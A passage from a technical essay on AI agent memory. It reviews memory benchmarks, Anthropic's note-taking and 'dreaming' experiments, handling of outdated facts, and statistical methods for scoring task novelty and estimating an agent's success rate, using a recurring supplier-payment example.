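Two plain searches came within three points of the score for the relevant passages alone, so a better memory system could gain little on this benchmark. A-Mem beat a single search by two points, but all 11 systems scored below two searches with Luna and the two other models in the study. On two harder benchmarks, PersonaMem-v2 and MINT-Eval, memory systems beat two searches in nine of 66 comparisons, by 3.9 points at most.

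LoCoMo scores are less reliable. Spencer cites a Penfield Labs audit that found mistakes in 99 of the benchmark's 1,540 reference answers (6.4%). The audit also found that a model grading answers accepted about 63% of deliberately wrong ones. A lead of a few points could therefore have nothing to do with memory. The best agents are also close to the maximum score already.

### How processing loses evidence

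Memory systems answered some questions that plain retrieval missed, but got others wrong that plain retrieval had right. He et al. call these gains the memory benefit and these losses the memory tax. To find the source of the losses, they traced sampled facts from the raw history into each system's store. In Memory-R2, 72.6% of the facts survived intact, 14.8% lost some information, 6.0% lost most of it, and 6.6% had no entry.

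A memory system also has to find the information it stores. MemoryOS preserved 98.4% of its sampled facts intact but scored ten points below two plain searches on LongMemEval-S with Luna. When He and colleagues gave the model the correct entries from MAGMA and LightMem without a search, its scores rose almost to the level it reached with the original passages. These stores therefore contained most of the evidence, but the search often failed to find it. In the cases the researchers inspected, the system had split the evidence across several entries, mixed it with unrelated material, or reworded it.

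A payment agent could easily lose its record of the June near miss this way. If the system rewrites the event as "Payment 41 went through after a phone call", the record is still accurate, but a search for "changed bank account" might not find it.

Changing the model also affected many of the systems more than it affected plain retrieval. When He et al. built the memory with one model and had another answer from it, accuracy often varied more than it did with raw history. A company that upgrades its agent's model might find that the agent makes worse use of the same records.

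### Why recall is weak evidence about judging tasks

An agent can tell from a benchmark question what to look for, but the instruction "Pay this invoice" gives no indication that it should search for earlier cases of changed accounts, so it has to think of that itself. Spencer cites MemoryArena, a benchmark on which agents that scored near the maximum on LoCoMo failed badly once they had to use memory to guide a series of decisions.

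To judge novelty, an agent must also notice when it has no relevant experience. LongMemEval's unanswerable questions come closest to testing this, and Spencer's experiments suggest that good recall doesn't guarantee it. The most accurate system declined to answer in only eight of 972 responses. When it was wrong, it gave a specific false answer 93.9% of the time, compared with 62.7% for the least accurate system. The most accurate system still made up fewer answers overall, but an agent that errs in the same way might confidently describe an earlier acquisition payment that never happened.

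An accuracy score doesn't cover stakes at all. Forgetting a supplier's holiday dates costs as many marks as forgetting its bank account.

### Anthropic's experiments with notes and dreaming

The experiments in Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), published on 6 November, are closer to agents' real work. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes them in detail. In the first, Claude answered a series of questions by querying a database. After each attempt, it received the correct answer and could save a note for later. Every question began in a new session, so Claude could carry over only what it had written down.

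Memory raised the mean scores of all three models covered in a Korean summary, 박정환's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026). Opus 5.5 rose from 0.655 without memory to 0.838 with it, and Sonnet 5.5 from 0.644 to 0.833. The older Opus 5 gained the most, starting at 0.564 and reaching roughly the same level as the other two.

Sonnet 4.6 saved scattered guesses that it hadn't tested, while most of Opus 5's notes contained a rule and how the model knew it was right. Sonnet 4.6 also answered without reading its notes more than half the time, while Sonnet 5 read its notes first nine times in ten. Telling Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and test its guesses nearly doubled its score, so some of what looks like poor memory is an agent not checking its notes.

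Anthropic also tried telling Claude to record only its failures. 机器之心 reports that Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 lost most of the benefit of memory under this rule. An agent using such a memory to judge its own tasks would also be unable to see how often its work had gone well.

These results come from unusually good conditions, since Claude found out the correct answer every time. A payment agent may not find out for weeks that it sent money to the wrong account, so its notes would contain more untested guesses.

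The second experiment used the video game Pokémon Red, in which players earn badges as they progress. After about 10,000 steps, the older Sonnet 3.7 had earned one badge and written 413 files in 225 folders. The newer Fable 5 had earned four badges and written nine files in two folders, plus a top-level file called global.md. Sonnet 3.7 had saved a file for nearly every battle, item and character. Many of these files went out of date as the game changed, and the model spent more and more time on its files. At one point it created six files and deleted nine in 17 steps without making a move in the game.

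Fable 5 saved plans, routes and tested rules, and left out anything the screen already showed. That seems sensible, but the two models differ in much more than their notes, so the comparison can't show that writing fewer files caused the progress. Fable 5's ten files would help a player decide what to do next, but they would make a poor task history.

A wrong note caused more trouble than a missing one might have. Claude recorded that a building near a mountain pass was on the east side of the mountain, when it was on the west. When it left the building, it decided it was already past the mountain and marked that part of the journey as finished. It then fell down a one-way ledge three times and never reached the next city. Anthropic ran its dreaming process on the same notes, in which Claude compared them with the session transcripts and corrected the location. With the corrected notes, Claude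 walked to the mountain and reached the city. This is only one case, and the correction depended on someone having kept the transcripts.

In a third experiment, Claude used dreaming to build a wiki, a set of linked pages, from about 350,000 internal files that belonged to Stainless, a software company Anthropic had bought. Opus 5 agents worked on it over 128 sessions. Anthropic then asked 25 questions about the files and scored the answers against a list of criteria:

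| What Claude could use | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki only | 48% |
| Search only | 53% |
| Wiki and search | 61% |

The combination also used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question than search alone. The eight-point difference is uncertain because the test had only 25 questions, but a test on company mergers found a larger difference. Claude scored 87% with the wiki and 73% with search alone on 24 questions, more than half of which required information from several documents. The wiki gave no clear benefit on another legal task, where Claude could usually find an answer in one file. For one collection of ten documents, Claude wrote a wiki 1.77 times the size of the originals.

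A wiki might help an agent answer questions that involve many records, such as whether any supplier has changed its bank account after an email. Finding one supplier's account number takes only a single record. These experiments tested Claude on questions about documents, not on whether a task was new, so this is an extrapolation.

Kumar (2026), writing for the company Hatchery in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, is more sceptical of the extra processing. Kumar reports that an agent searching its own event log matched or beat specialised systems on all the major memory benchmarks, and that dreaming added nothing over the logs for strong models. Kumar's explanation is that the agent could decide what to leave out once it knew the question. The agent also used database queries, which would suit a task history well because they can count past cases.

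### Longer histories change the ranking

An agent may keep its memory for years, but most benchmarks cover short histories. Spencer built a test to see whether the short histories affect the results. A program first generated facts about six fictional users, with start and end dates for each fact. A language model then wrote chats and emails containing those facts. The answers existed before the text, so nobody had to extract them from it.

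Spencer compared five memory designs after three weeks of history and again after nine. One kept a fixed-size summary by removing lower-priority entries. It scored highest of the basic designs at three weeks, with 94.2%, but by week nine its accuracy on material from the early weeks had fallen from 96.3% to 72.2%. By then, a graph that recorded the source of each claim had risen to 90.4% overall, above the fixed-size summary. A layered design, which kept a full store beneath a short summary, scored 96.8% at three weeks and 93.2% at nine.

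The test had only six simulated users, but the reversal appeared for all six when a second model re-marked the answers. It also has a simple explanation, since the fixed summary had removed the early facts. Nine weeks would cover only nine of the packaging firm's invoices, and a design that loses a quarter of its early material in that time would be poorly suited to keeping records of rare payments.

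Memory was not clearly more accurate than giving the model the entire history, even at nine weeks. Which approach scored higher depended on which model graded the answers. But the layered design roughly halved the cost of reading for each question, and that saving should grow as the history gets longer.

### Facts that change

Old records can do more harm than having none. Bronsdon (2026), in *The State of Agent Memory*, reports a test called TEPA, in which facts changed after an agent had stored them. The scores were:

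| Type of memory | Score |
|---|---|
| Append-only (old entries stay) | 0.210 |
| Newest entry wins | 0.210 |
| No memory | 0.309 |
| Retires outdated entries | 0.950 |

In the test, the agent did worse when its memory added new records without removing old ones than when it started with no memory. A company can still keep its task history, but the system should mark an old account number as out of date and withhold it when the agent is deciding where to send money. A company that sells agent memory sponsors Bronsdon's newsletter, though the test compares kinds of memory, not products.

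Adding dates to the records may not be enough. In Spencer's experiments, the model answered 72 of 81 questions correctly when given a graph with a separate dated entry for each version of a fact, compared with 79 when given ordinary prose that included the same history. Showing the replaced versions had reintroduced the old values, and the model sometimes used them.

A system can also fail to recognise which entry a new fact replaces. In *StaleBench* (2026), a language model rewrote or deleted old entries as new facts arrived. It then answered 98.0% of questions correctly under the best conditions, but only 81.3% when the new facts lacked wording that tied them to the old entries. A message that used the short form of a name often failed to retrieve the entry stored under the full name, so the old entry stayed unchanged. Similarly, an email about "the packaging people" might never lead the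 payment agent to update the supplier's official record.

In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found more research on accumulating and retrieving information than on controlling, repairing or giving it up. They call rollback, which means undoing a bad memory and whatever followed from it, the rarest capability. Their review doesn't cover all the research, but the imbalance is consistent with the benchmarks, where a system can score well without having to correct itself.

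### When old tasks look new and changed tasks look familiar

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested memory on recurring tasks. It used ARC puzzles, in which a hidden rule turns one grid of coloured squares into another. The agent saw each of 25 puzzles eight times, usually with other puzzles in between and always with a new grid, so it could reuse the rule but not the answer. It received a one-point penalty for each wrong answer or request for an example, and the maximum penalty of 16 points for failing a puzzle.

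After this stream, the researchers compared an agent that had kept its memory with one whose memory they wiped before every puzzle. They calculated the share of the cost that memory saved:

S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

U₀ is the average cost with the memory wiped, and U is the average cost with it intact. If an agent's cost on a puzzle is eight points without memory and six with it, S is (8 − 6)/8, or 0.25.

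The agent's own notes saved little. With the model GLM-5.3 Flash, S was 0.12 on puzzles the agent had seen before, and the margin of error included zero. Storing the examples and showing them again gave an S of 0.44. S reached 0.74 only when the researchers told the agent to write, check and reuse a program for each puzzle. On puzzles the agent had never seen, its notes saved almost nothing with or without this guidance.

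A simpler system did about as well without requiring the agent to look anything up. It saved a program for each puzzle, ran it automatically whenever that puzzle returned, and scored 0.81. Each puzzle kept the same identifier throughout the run, so the system could find the right program without searching for similar cases. An agent that handles invoices could use supplier numbers in the same way.

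Missed records bias the agent in a predictable direction. Novelty depends on the distance to the nearest past case, but the agent can measure distance only to the cases it retrieves. If E is the full store and R is the set of retrieved records, then

min D(e, x) over R ≥ min D(e, x) over E.

Missing a record can make a task look newer than it is, but never more familiar, because the closest record the search finds can't be closer than the closest one in memory. Suppose the forty-second packaging invoice arrives, at a distance of 0 from the earlier ones. If the search misses all of those and finds only the monthly summary, at a distance of 0.52, the invoice is above the 0.3 threshold and counts as new.

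Outdated records bias the agent the other way, toward treating tasks as familiar, because keeping an extra case can only reduce the smallest distance or leave it unchanged. An invoice that arrives in July with the supplier's old account, ending in 4471, would closely match 40 successful payments, so its score would be close to zero even if the account had closed. Bronsdon describes a milder case from everyday use, in which an agent reported a vendor's approval as still pending a week after Bronsdon had dealt with it.

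When an agent mistakes a familiar task for a new one, it wastes time on unnecessary checks. At 25 minutes each, 20 such checks would take an accountant more than eight hours. Mistaking a new task for a familiar one is usually worse because the agent skips the check and may not learn of the error until the money has been sent.

Searching memory again is an easy way to reduce how often an agent mistakes a familiar task for a new one. On LongMemEval-S, a second plain search raised Luna's score from 82% to 90%, and an agent could use its second search to look for an exact supplier or account number. More searching won't correct outdated records, and a wider search may bring up more of them, so the agent has to check the details its next action depends on against a current source, such as the company's approved supplier list.

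## Scoring novelty by comparison with stored tasks

Once an agent has found its records, it must still judge whether the current task is new. Usually, it chooses what to compare, turns that into an embedding, measures how close the embedding is to those of past tasks, and checks the result against a threshold. Researchers have seldom tested this method on agents' tasks. Most of the evidence comes from outlier detection, from memory systems that decide which facts to store, and from semantic caches. A semantic cache saves a model's answers and reuses one when a new question is similar enough to an old one, so it can fail in the same way as an agent that mistakes a new task for a familiar one.

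### Choosing what to compare

The user's request is the easiest part of a task to compare, but names and numbers can dominate its embedding. *Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that saves money by reusing plans from earlier tasks. Comparing whole requests gave too much weight to details such as company names, so the system matched tasks that needed different plans and missed others that could have shared one. Instead, a small model reduces each request to a keyword, such as "mean calculation" for a request to average the numbers in a document, and the system looks for an exact match. Matching by keyword reduced both kinds of error.

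*A Plan Reuse Mechanism for LLM-Driven Agent* (2025) describes a system that removes the details from a request before comparing it with earlier ones. At a similarity threshold of 0.75, the system recognised 95% of the requests that could reuse an earlier plan, compared with 83% when the details were left in. Removing details helps an agent find a plan, but it would also hide a change of bank account. An agent that embeds only the general request therefore still needs an exact check of the account number.

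Comparing requests also misses changes in the agent's surroundings. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested agents that work through a computer's command line on tasks with a known solution. They kept the wording of each request but broke one assumption behind the solution, for example by making a folder read-only. Across seven models, average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on one set of tasks, and from 56.2% to 39.8% on the set with the smallest drop. Comparing only the requests would give every changed task a novelty of zero. Telling the agents what had changed recovered a substantial part of the loss. A novelty score would help less, since it can only show that something is different.

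*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) embeds the instruction together with up to 500 characters of what the agent first observes, which helps separate tasks that share a goal but start from different states. The first observation might show that an invoice is in a foreign currency. But the agent might not discover that a folder is read-only until ten steps in, so it should score novelty again when a tool returns something unexpected.

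The agent can also compare its plan, its tools and the effects it expects, provided that it drafts a plan before acting. Suppose somebody asks the payment agent to set up a repeating payment:

| What to compare | Payment 41 | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Pay the packaging firm's invoice" | "Pay the packaging firm's invoice every week" |
| Plan | Match the invoice to its purchase order, then pay | Create a repeating payment |
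| Tools | Purchase orders, bank transfer | Standing orders |
| Expected effects | $2,000 leaves the account once | $2,000 leaves the account every week until somebody stops it |

The requests differ by two words, but the agent has never used the standing-order tool, and later payments will go out without an invoice check. The agent could score the novelty of each row separately and use the highest of the four scores, because an average could hide an unfamiliar tool behind a familiar request. This scoring method is a suggestion and has not been tested.

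### The nearest stored task

The simplest score is the nearest-case distance used earlier:

novelty = 1 − highest cosine similarity

In *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use this formula as one of five factors in deciding which facts from a conversation to store. They measured the decisions with an F1 score, which rewards a system for keeping the useful facts and rejecting the rest. Removing novelty lowered F1 from 0.583 to 0.555, while removing the type of fact lowered it to 0.476, so novelty helped, but less than the type of fact did.

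Nearest-neighbour methods have a good record in outlier detection generally. In *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019) found that these methods compared favourably with other leading detectors on a set of synthetic benchmarks.

For an agent, the main weakness is that one similar record lowers the novelty score as much as 40 do. If the payment agent has paid a foreign supplier once, a second foreign payment with a similarity of 0.95 to the first gets a novelty score of 0.05. A packaging invoice that is equally similar to 40 earlier ones gets the same score.

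The most similar stored task can also be the wrong match. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (Basu, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.91 between "check email" and "send email", although they need different tools, and only 0.65 between two phrasings of the same request. An agent that had only ever checked email would give sending email a novelty score (1 − similarity) of 0.09, while a reworded version of a familiar task would score 0.35. Any threshold low enough to flag the new task would also flag the reworded one, but comparing the tools each task needs would tell them apart.

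These mistakes are common when the threshold is loose. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, tested caches on about 210,000 requests from two public benchmarks and found that a loose threshold gave wrong answers to 11–34% of requests. In their example, a cache answers a question about pausing a subscription with instructions for cancelling it. The true error rates are probably lower, because a human check found labelling errors in the benchmarks that inflate these figures.

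### Averaging over several neighbours

Looking at several neighbours makes the score less dependent on a single record. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) sets out three ways to do this with the K nearest records:

- the distance to the K-th nearest record
- the average distance to all K
- the length of the average arrow from the new case to its K neighbours.

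*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) uses the K-th distance, which requires no assumption about how the past cases are distributed. The arrow measure also captures direction. Suppose an agent compares payments only by amount, K is 2, and a $2,000 invoice arrives. If the nearest past payments are $1,900 and $2,100, the average distance is $100, but the arrows point in opposite directions and cancel out to zero. If both are $1,900, the average distance is still $100, and the average arrow is also $100 long because the invoice is larger than both neighbours. The average distance alone doesn't show this difference.

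Wang and colleagues describe an agent that keeps a log of completed tasks. For each new task, it uses the ten most similar ones to choose how to draw on its memory, for instance by reading old trajectories directly or by first extracting a strategy from them. If the average cosine similarity of those ten to the new task is below 0.7, the agent ignores them and uses whichever approach has worked best overall. The full method had the highest success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, but those results don't isolate the effect of the 0.7 check. The agent is one of the few that use such a score to decide how to do a task.

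An average can make a rare task look new even when the agent has done it before. Suppose the agent has completed exactly this task twice, so two records have a similarity of 1, and the next eight have a similarity of 0.5. The average is 0.6, which is below the cut-off. The agent could report the highest similarity alongside the average, so that the exact match is visible. Repeated records can also make a task look more familiar than it is, because ten retries of one failed payment would look like ten separate experiences. Counting each task identifier once would prevent this.

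### SAGE: a score based on density

Averaging over the K nearest neighbours requires choosing K. *SAGE* instead includes every stored memory and gives close ones far more weight. The researchers tested it only on storing facts from conversations, so using it for an agent's task history would be a new application.

The score starts from the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which plays the role of a bell curve for directions. Place one of these curves on each stored memory. For a memory whose cosine similarity to the new item is cos, the height of the curve at the new item is proportional to

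exp(k × cos)

where k is the concentration. A large k makes the curve narrow, so only very close memories contribute much. Averaging the heights over all N memories gives an estimate of density, meaning how crowded the store is around the new item. Taking the logarithm and dividing by k puts the result back on the scale of cosine similarity:

s = (1/k) × log[(exp(k × cos₁) + … + exp(k × cos_N)) / N]

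If every memory has the same similarity to the new item, s equals that similarity. It always lies between −1 and 1, so the last step turns it into a novelty between 0 and 1:

novelty = (1 − s)/2

Take k = 10 and a store of four memories, and compare two items. Item A has similarities of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. Item B has 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Since exp(8) is about 2,981 and exp(2) is about 7.4, the calculation is:

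| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of exp(10 × cos) | 2,238 | 751 |
| Logarithm | 7.71 | 6.62 |
| s | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Novelty | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The nearest-neighbour formula would give both items 0.2. SAGE's score gives item B a higher novelty because only one memory supports it.

SAGE estimates k from the store. It first averages all the memory embeddings and takes the length of the result, R, which statisticians call the mean resultant length. R is close to 1 if the embeddings point in nearly the same direction and close to 0 if they are scattered. With d dimensions, the estimate is

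k ≈ R(d − R²)/(1 − R²).

The threshold also changes with the store. SAGE divides the number of memories by the volume they occupy to get a density ρ, and sets the threshold to

τ = 0.025 + 0.25 × exp(−2ρ).

SAGE then smooths this value so that a few new memories can't move it suddenly. New facts tend to score lower as the store gets more crowded, so the threshold τ falls to let them in. SAGE ignores a fact that scores below τ as redundant and stores one that scores at least τ + 0.025 as new. If the score falls between these cutoffs, a language model merges the fact with an existing memory. With τ at 0.10, item A would go to the model and item B would count as new.

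### Results on conversations

Mem0 uses a language model to make each storage decision. SAGE was compared with it on the LoCoMo benchmark, where answers were scored by how many words they shared with the reference answer. SAGE had the higher average score with all seven open-weight models, by between 0.03 and 2.4 points out of 100. With GPT-4o-mini, Mem0 was ahead by 0.2 points.

The savings in model calls were clearer but uneven. These totals include the 1,696 calls that both systems made to extract facts:

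| Model | Calls with Mem0 | Calls with SAGE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,269 | 1,889 | −42% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3,217 | 2,297 | −29% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,800 | 1,722 | −4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,045 | 2,093 | +2% |

The paper's text reports savings of 29–42% for seven of the eight models, but the full results show only 4% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The researchers exclude Llama-3.2-1B because 79% of Mem0's calls with it produced malformed output. With GPT-4o-mini, the cost of adding memories fell from $1.24 to $0.36.

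Sending uncertain cases to a model only helps if the model judges them well. Xin and Abouelseoud gave their caches a similar middle band, in which a second model checked whether the old answer fitted the new question. A perfect checker would have let the cache reuse answers for an extra 20–28% of requests at the same error rate. An off-the-shelf checker added 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points on one benchmark and made results worse on the other. Training the checker on examples from the same data helped considerably. Training one for a payment agent would require cases in which a person had judged whether two tasks were alike.

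### When density stops mattering

The worked example used k = 10, but SAGE's own formula can give a much larger value. With 768 dimensions, a common size for embeddings, and R = 0.6, it gives

k ≈ 0.6 × (768 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36) ≈ 720.

At that size, the closest memory decides almost everything. Let M be the highest cosine similarity. The average inside the logarithm can't be larger than exp(k × M), and it can't be smaller than exp(k × M)/N, because that one term is part of the sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by k gives

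M − log(N)/k ≤ s ≤ M.

With 1,000 memories, log(N)/k is 6.9/720, or about 0.01. Density can therefore change the novelty score by at most 0.005, a fifth of the width of the middle band, so SAGE's score is about half the nearest-neighbour score. Items A and B now score 0.1002 and 0.1010.

The size of k depends heavily on the embedding model. In a big store, R² is roughly the average similarity between two memories. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu, 2026) reports that random pairs of questions have an average similarity of 0.69–0.76 with gte-base (768 dimensions), which would put k between about 2,100 and 2,800. With MiniLM (384 dimensions), the average is close to zero. If it were exactly zero, a store of 1,000 texts would have a k of about 12, and density would matter a great deal. An average of 0.1 would raise k to about 136.

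*SAGE* does not report the values of k or the number of dimensions in its embeddings, and its appendices do not discuss what happens when k is large. One appendix proves that s lies between −1 and 1, which is true for any positive k. Another explains how density affects the threshold. Density still has this effect when k is large, but the threshold at any moment is the same for every item, so it can't distinguish item A from item B.

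The threshold's density measure is also sensitive to how widely the memories are spread, because it calculates volume by multiplying their ranges along 16 directions. If 20 memories span 1.5 in each direction, the volume is about 657 and the threshold, before smoothing, is 0.26. If they span 1.0, the volume is 1 and the threshold drops to its minimum of 0.025.

The overall density of a memory store has also been a poor predictor of falling accuracy. *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay, 2026) examined 805 saved stores from 13 memory methods to test whether growing similarity among memories warned of such a decline. Average similarity gave no advance warning in the median case, though only seven series of stores allowed that comparison. When classifiers trained on similarity and other statistics were applied to new runs, 56.9% of their predictions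 for stable, size-limited stores were false alarms. The study examined whole stores and provides little evidence about single tasks, but its results are a reason for caution about basing a novelty threshold on overall density.

A designer could set k to 10 by hand, but averaging over the whole store would then hide rare precedents. Suppose the agent has done exactly this task once and its other 999 records are unrelated, with similarities of 0. The task's novelty score is 0.34, not far below the 0.5 that a task unlike anything in the store would get. Averaging over only the ten nearest records lowers the score to 0.12. A density score limited to nearby records, with a k tested on real tasks, seems a better starting point than SAGE's formula.

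### Setting the threshold from past tasks

A threshold that works in one system may be useless in another. Wang and colleagues chose 0.7 using a small validation set. In *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026), a threshold of 0.6 worked best for retrieving tips from earlier tasks, and a lower one also retrieved tips from only loosely related tasks. Kulkarni and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.55, set for the embedding model MiniLM, matched every question when used with gte-base. If an agent's embedding model is changed but the old threshold is kept, the agent might never classify a task as new.

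Even with the same embedding model, a threshold can change a lot depending on the text used to calculate it. For a simpler version of SAGE with a fixed threshold, the researchers wanted to skip the 20% of facts that the store already covered best. To avoid choosing the threshold from the benchmark, they calculated it from computer-generated text. Text written from templates gave 0.892, a wide-ranging life story gave 0.443, and a diary on a narrow subject gave 0.572. They chose the diary setting that matched LoCoMo's value, so the benchmark still influenced the result.

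Setting the threshold from the agent's own history is safer. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) does this for outlier detection by sorting the K-th-neighbour distances of past cases and choosing a cut-off from the list. With 100 cases and an error rate of 5%, the cut-off is the 95th-smallest distance.

A conformal p-value applies the same idea to each new case and comes with a guarantee. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, split past data in two. For an agent, one part would be the store of tasks it compares against. The other would be a set of n ordinary tasks kept out of the store, each with its own novelty score. The p-value of a new task is then

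p = (1 + number of the n tasks at least as novel)/(n + 1).

The n tasks have to be kept out of the store. Otherwise each would match itself and get a novelty score of zero, and every new task would look unusual by comparison.

Suppose n is 99 and the payment agent's monthly summary in a new format has a novelty of 0.52. If two of the 99 tasks scored 0.52 or more, p is (1 + 2)/100, or 0.03. An agent that flags tasks with p of 0.05 or less would flag the summary. A p of 0.03 means that about 3% of ordinary tasks would look at least this unusual, not that there is a 97% chance the summary is new.

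The guarantee requires exchangeability. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) defines a sequence as exchangeable if reordering it does not change its joint probability distribution. If the new task is exchangeable with the other 99 tasks, its novelty score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 5% chance of ranking in the top five, which gives a p-value of 0.05 or less. Ties can only lower this false-alarm rate.

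That 5% is an average over many possible sets of 99 tasks. Bates and colleagues warn that an "unlucky" set can produce more false alarms than intended, and offer a stricter version that limits this risk. With 99 tasks and a cut-off of 0.05, about one set in ten would give a false-alarm rate above 8%. A larger set reduces this variation and allows finer cut-offs, since 99 tasks can never produce a p-value below 0.01. An agent with a short history could use leave-one-out methods, which score each past task against the others instead of setting half of them aside.

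Even at the intended false-alarm rate, checking flagged tasks may take a lot of staff time. An agent that handles 1,000 ordinary tasks a month would flag about 50 of them at a cut-off of 0.05, and checking them would take almost 21 hours at 25 minutes each. The guarantee also covers only false alarms. If sending an email looks almost identical to checking one, the p-value will be high and the agent will miss the difference, however many past tasks it has stored.

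An agent's work often breaks exchangeability. Tax returns arrive at the end of the year, and the company takes on new suppliers. The agent's store also keeps growing, which gives later tasks lower novelty scores than earlier ones. Xin and Abouelseoud saw a related problem in customer-support messages that spanned several years. The share of correct matches drifted, and training their checker on older messages made its decisions worse. A simple statistical test for sudden changes detected the problem. An agent could run a similar test on its novelty scores and, if they have shifted, rescore a recent set of tasks against the current store. That set should include ordinary tasks the agent handed to a person. Leaving them out would make the history look more routine than it was, and the agent would flag too many later tasks.

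## Judging novelty from past results and early signs of trouble

A task can closely match an agent's records even if the agent usually gets it wrong. If the payment agent had failed at the same currency conversion ten times, the eleventh attempt would get a novelty score near zero. The agent therefore needs to judge whether it is likely to succeed. It can estimate this from the results of similar tasks before it starts, then look for signs as it works that this task is different.

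### Estimating success from past attempts

The simplest estimate is the share of past attempts that succeeded. After 40 correct payments in 40 attempts this gives 100%, which leaves no room for a failure the agent hasn't met yet. Laplace's rule allows for one by adding an imaginary success and an imaginary failure:

estimated success rate = (successes + 1)/(attempts + 2)

For the 40 payments, the result is 41/42, or 97.6%. With no attempts at all, it is 1/2.

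The true rate could still be noticeably lower. Suppose each payment fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of 40 clean payments in a row is then (1 − p)^40, and setting that to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

An agent that got one payment in 14 wrong would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect record after 40. The bound falls slowly as clean attempts accumulate:

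| Clean attempts | Failure rate by Laplace's rule | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 95% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 26% |
| 40 | 2.4% | 7.2% |
| 300 | 0.33% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.03% | 0.1% |

An earlier example assumed that the agent would get an acquisition payment wrong 0.1% of the time. Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, or 58 years of weekly invoices. A company that pays 50 suppliers a week could show this in 60 weeks, but only if all those payments are equally easy to get right. No company makes enough acquisitions to show it for acquisition payments.

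A single failure also changes these estimates a lot. If the near miss in June counts as a failure, the agent has 40 successes in 41 attempts. Laplace's rule then gives 95.3%, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 11%. The money did reach the right account, so the company might prefer to count a success. But if it wants to know how the agent would do without the rule that held the transfer, it should count a failure.

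The agent also shouldn't grade its own results. *From Language to Action* (2026) describes a robot-planning agent whose memories were labelled according to whether the agent believed it had succeeded. Memory slightly lowered one model's performance on one task, and the researchers suspect false labels were the reason. In a payment agent's history, failures labelled as successes would make the upper bound on the failure rate too low.

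### Choosing which attempts to count

The estimate depends heavily on which past tasks the agent treats as similar. Suppose a third supplier changes its bank account. The agent has handled two such changes, one without trouble and one that ended in the June near miss. Counting only those two gives an estimated success rate of 2/4, or 50%, and an upper bound on the failure rate of 97%. Counting all 41 payments to the packaging firm instead gives an estimated success rate of 95.3%. The two account changes are more similar to the new task, but they are too few to show much except that the agent has little evidence.

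A compromise is to count every past task but give less similar ones less weight. If task i has weight w and result y (1 for success, 0 for failure), Laplace's rule becomes

estimated success rate = (1 + sum of w × y)/(2 + sum of w).

Suppose the agent is preparing its first acquisition payment and gives each of 40 successful invoice payments a weight of 0.05. Together they count as two successes, so the estimated chance of success is 3/4. Treating them as two attempts puts an upper bound of 78% on the failure rate. The task therefore counts as new, because the agent's experience is almost no help in predicting how it will go.

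Cosine similarity would be a poor weight. At the similarity of 0.36 used earlier, the 40 invoices would count as 14.4 successes, and the estimate would rise to 94%. The weights should reflect how well results on one kind of task have predicted results on the other. This weighted version is a suggestion that a company would need to test on its own records.

Past results do predict failure well when the agent has attempted the same task before. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, measured this with AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen failed attempt gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They used 6,727 attempts by 17 models at tasks in ten domains:

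| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The same model's other attempts at the same task | 0.894 |
| The current attempt only | 0.726 |
| Both | 0.923 |

The history predicted better than a record of the attempt itself, and combining them added only 0.029. But most of an agent's tasks won't be exact repeats. Predicting failure on unseen coding tasks from the wording of the request and the name of the project gave an AUROC of only about 0.6. Predictions from a difficulty rating and subject area assigned by a benchmark's designers reached 0.826 on the set in the table. Results from similar tasks would probably be less useful than results from the same one, but how much less depends on whether the agent identifies the features that make a task hard.

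### Learning whether a memory applies

Laplace's rule can also score individual memories. *Memory as Belief* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) represents each memory's usefulness as a Beta distribution, a curve over values between 0 and 1. The curve starts as Beta(1, 1), which is flat. If the system only counted results, each success would add one to the first number and each failure would add one to the second, and the curve's mean would equal Laplace's estimate.

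The paper compares a memory that succeeded in its only use with one that succeeded in 97 out of 100 uses. The first has the higher raw success rate, but the second is clearly the safer choice. Estimating the success rates with a Beta distribution gives averages of 67% for the first and 96% for the second. There is a 5% chance that the first memory's true rate is below 22%, and a 5% chance that the second's is below 92.5%.

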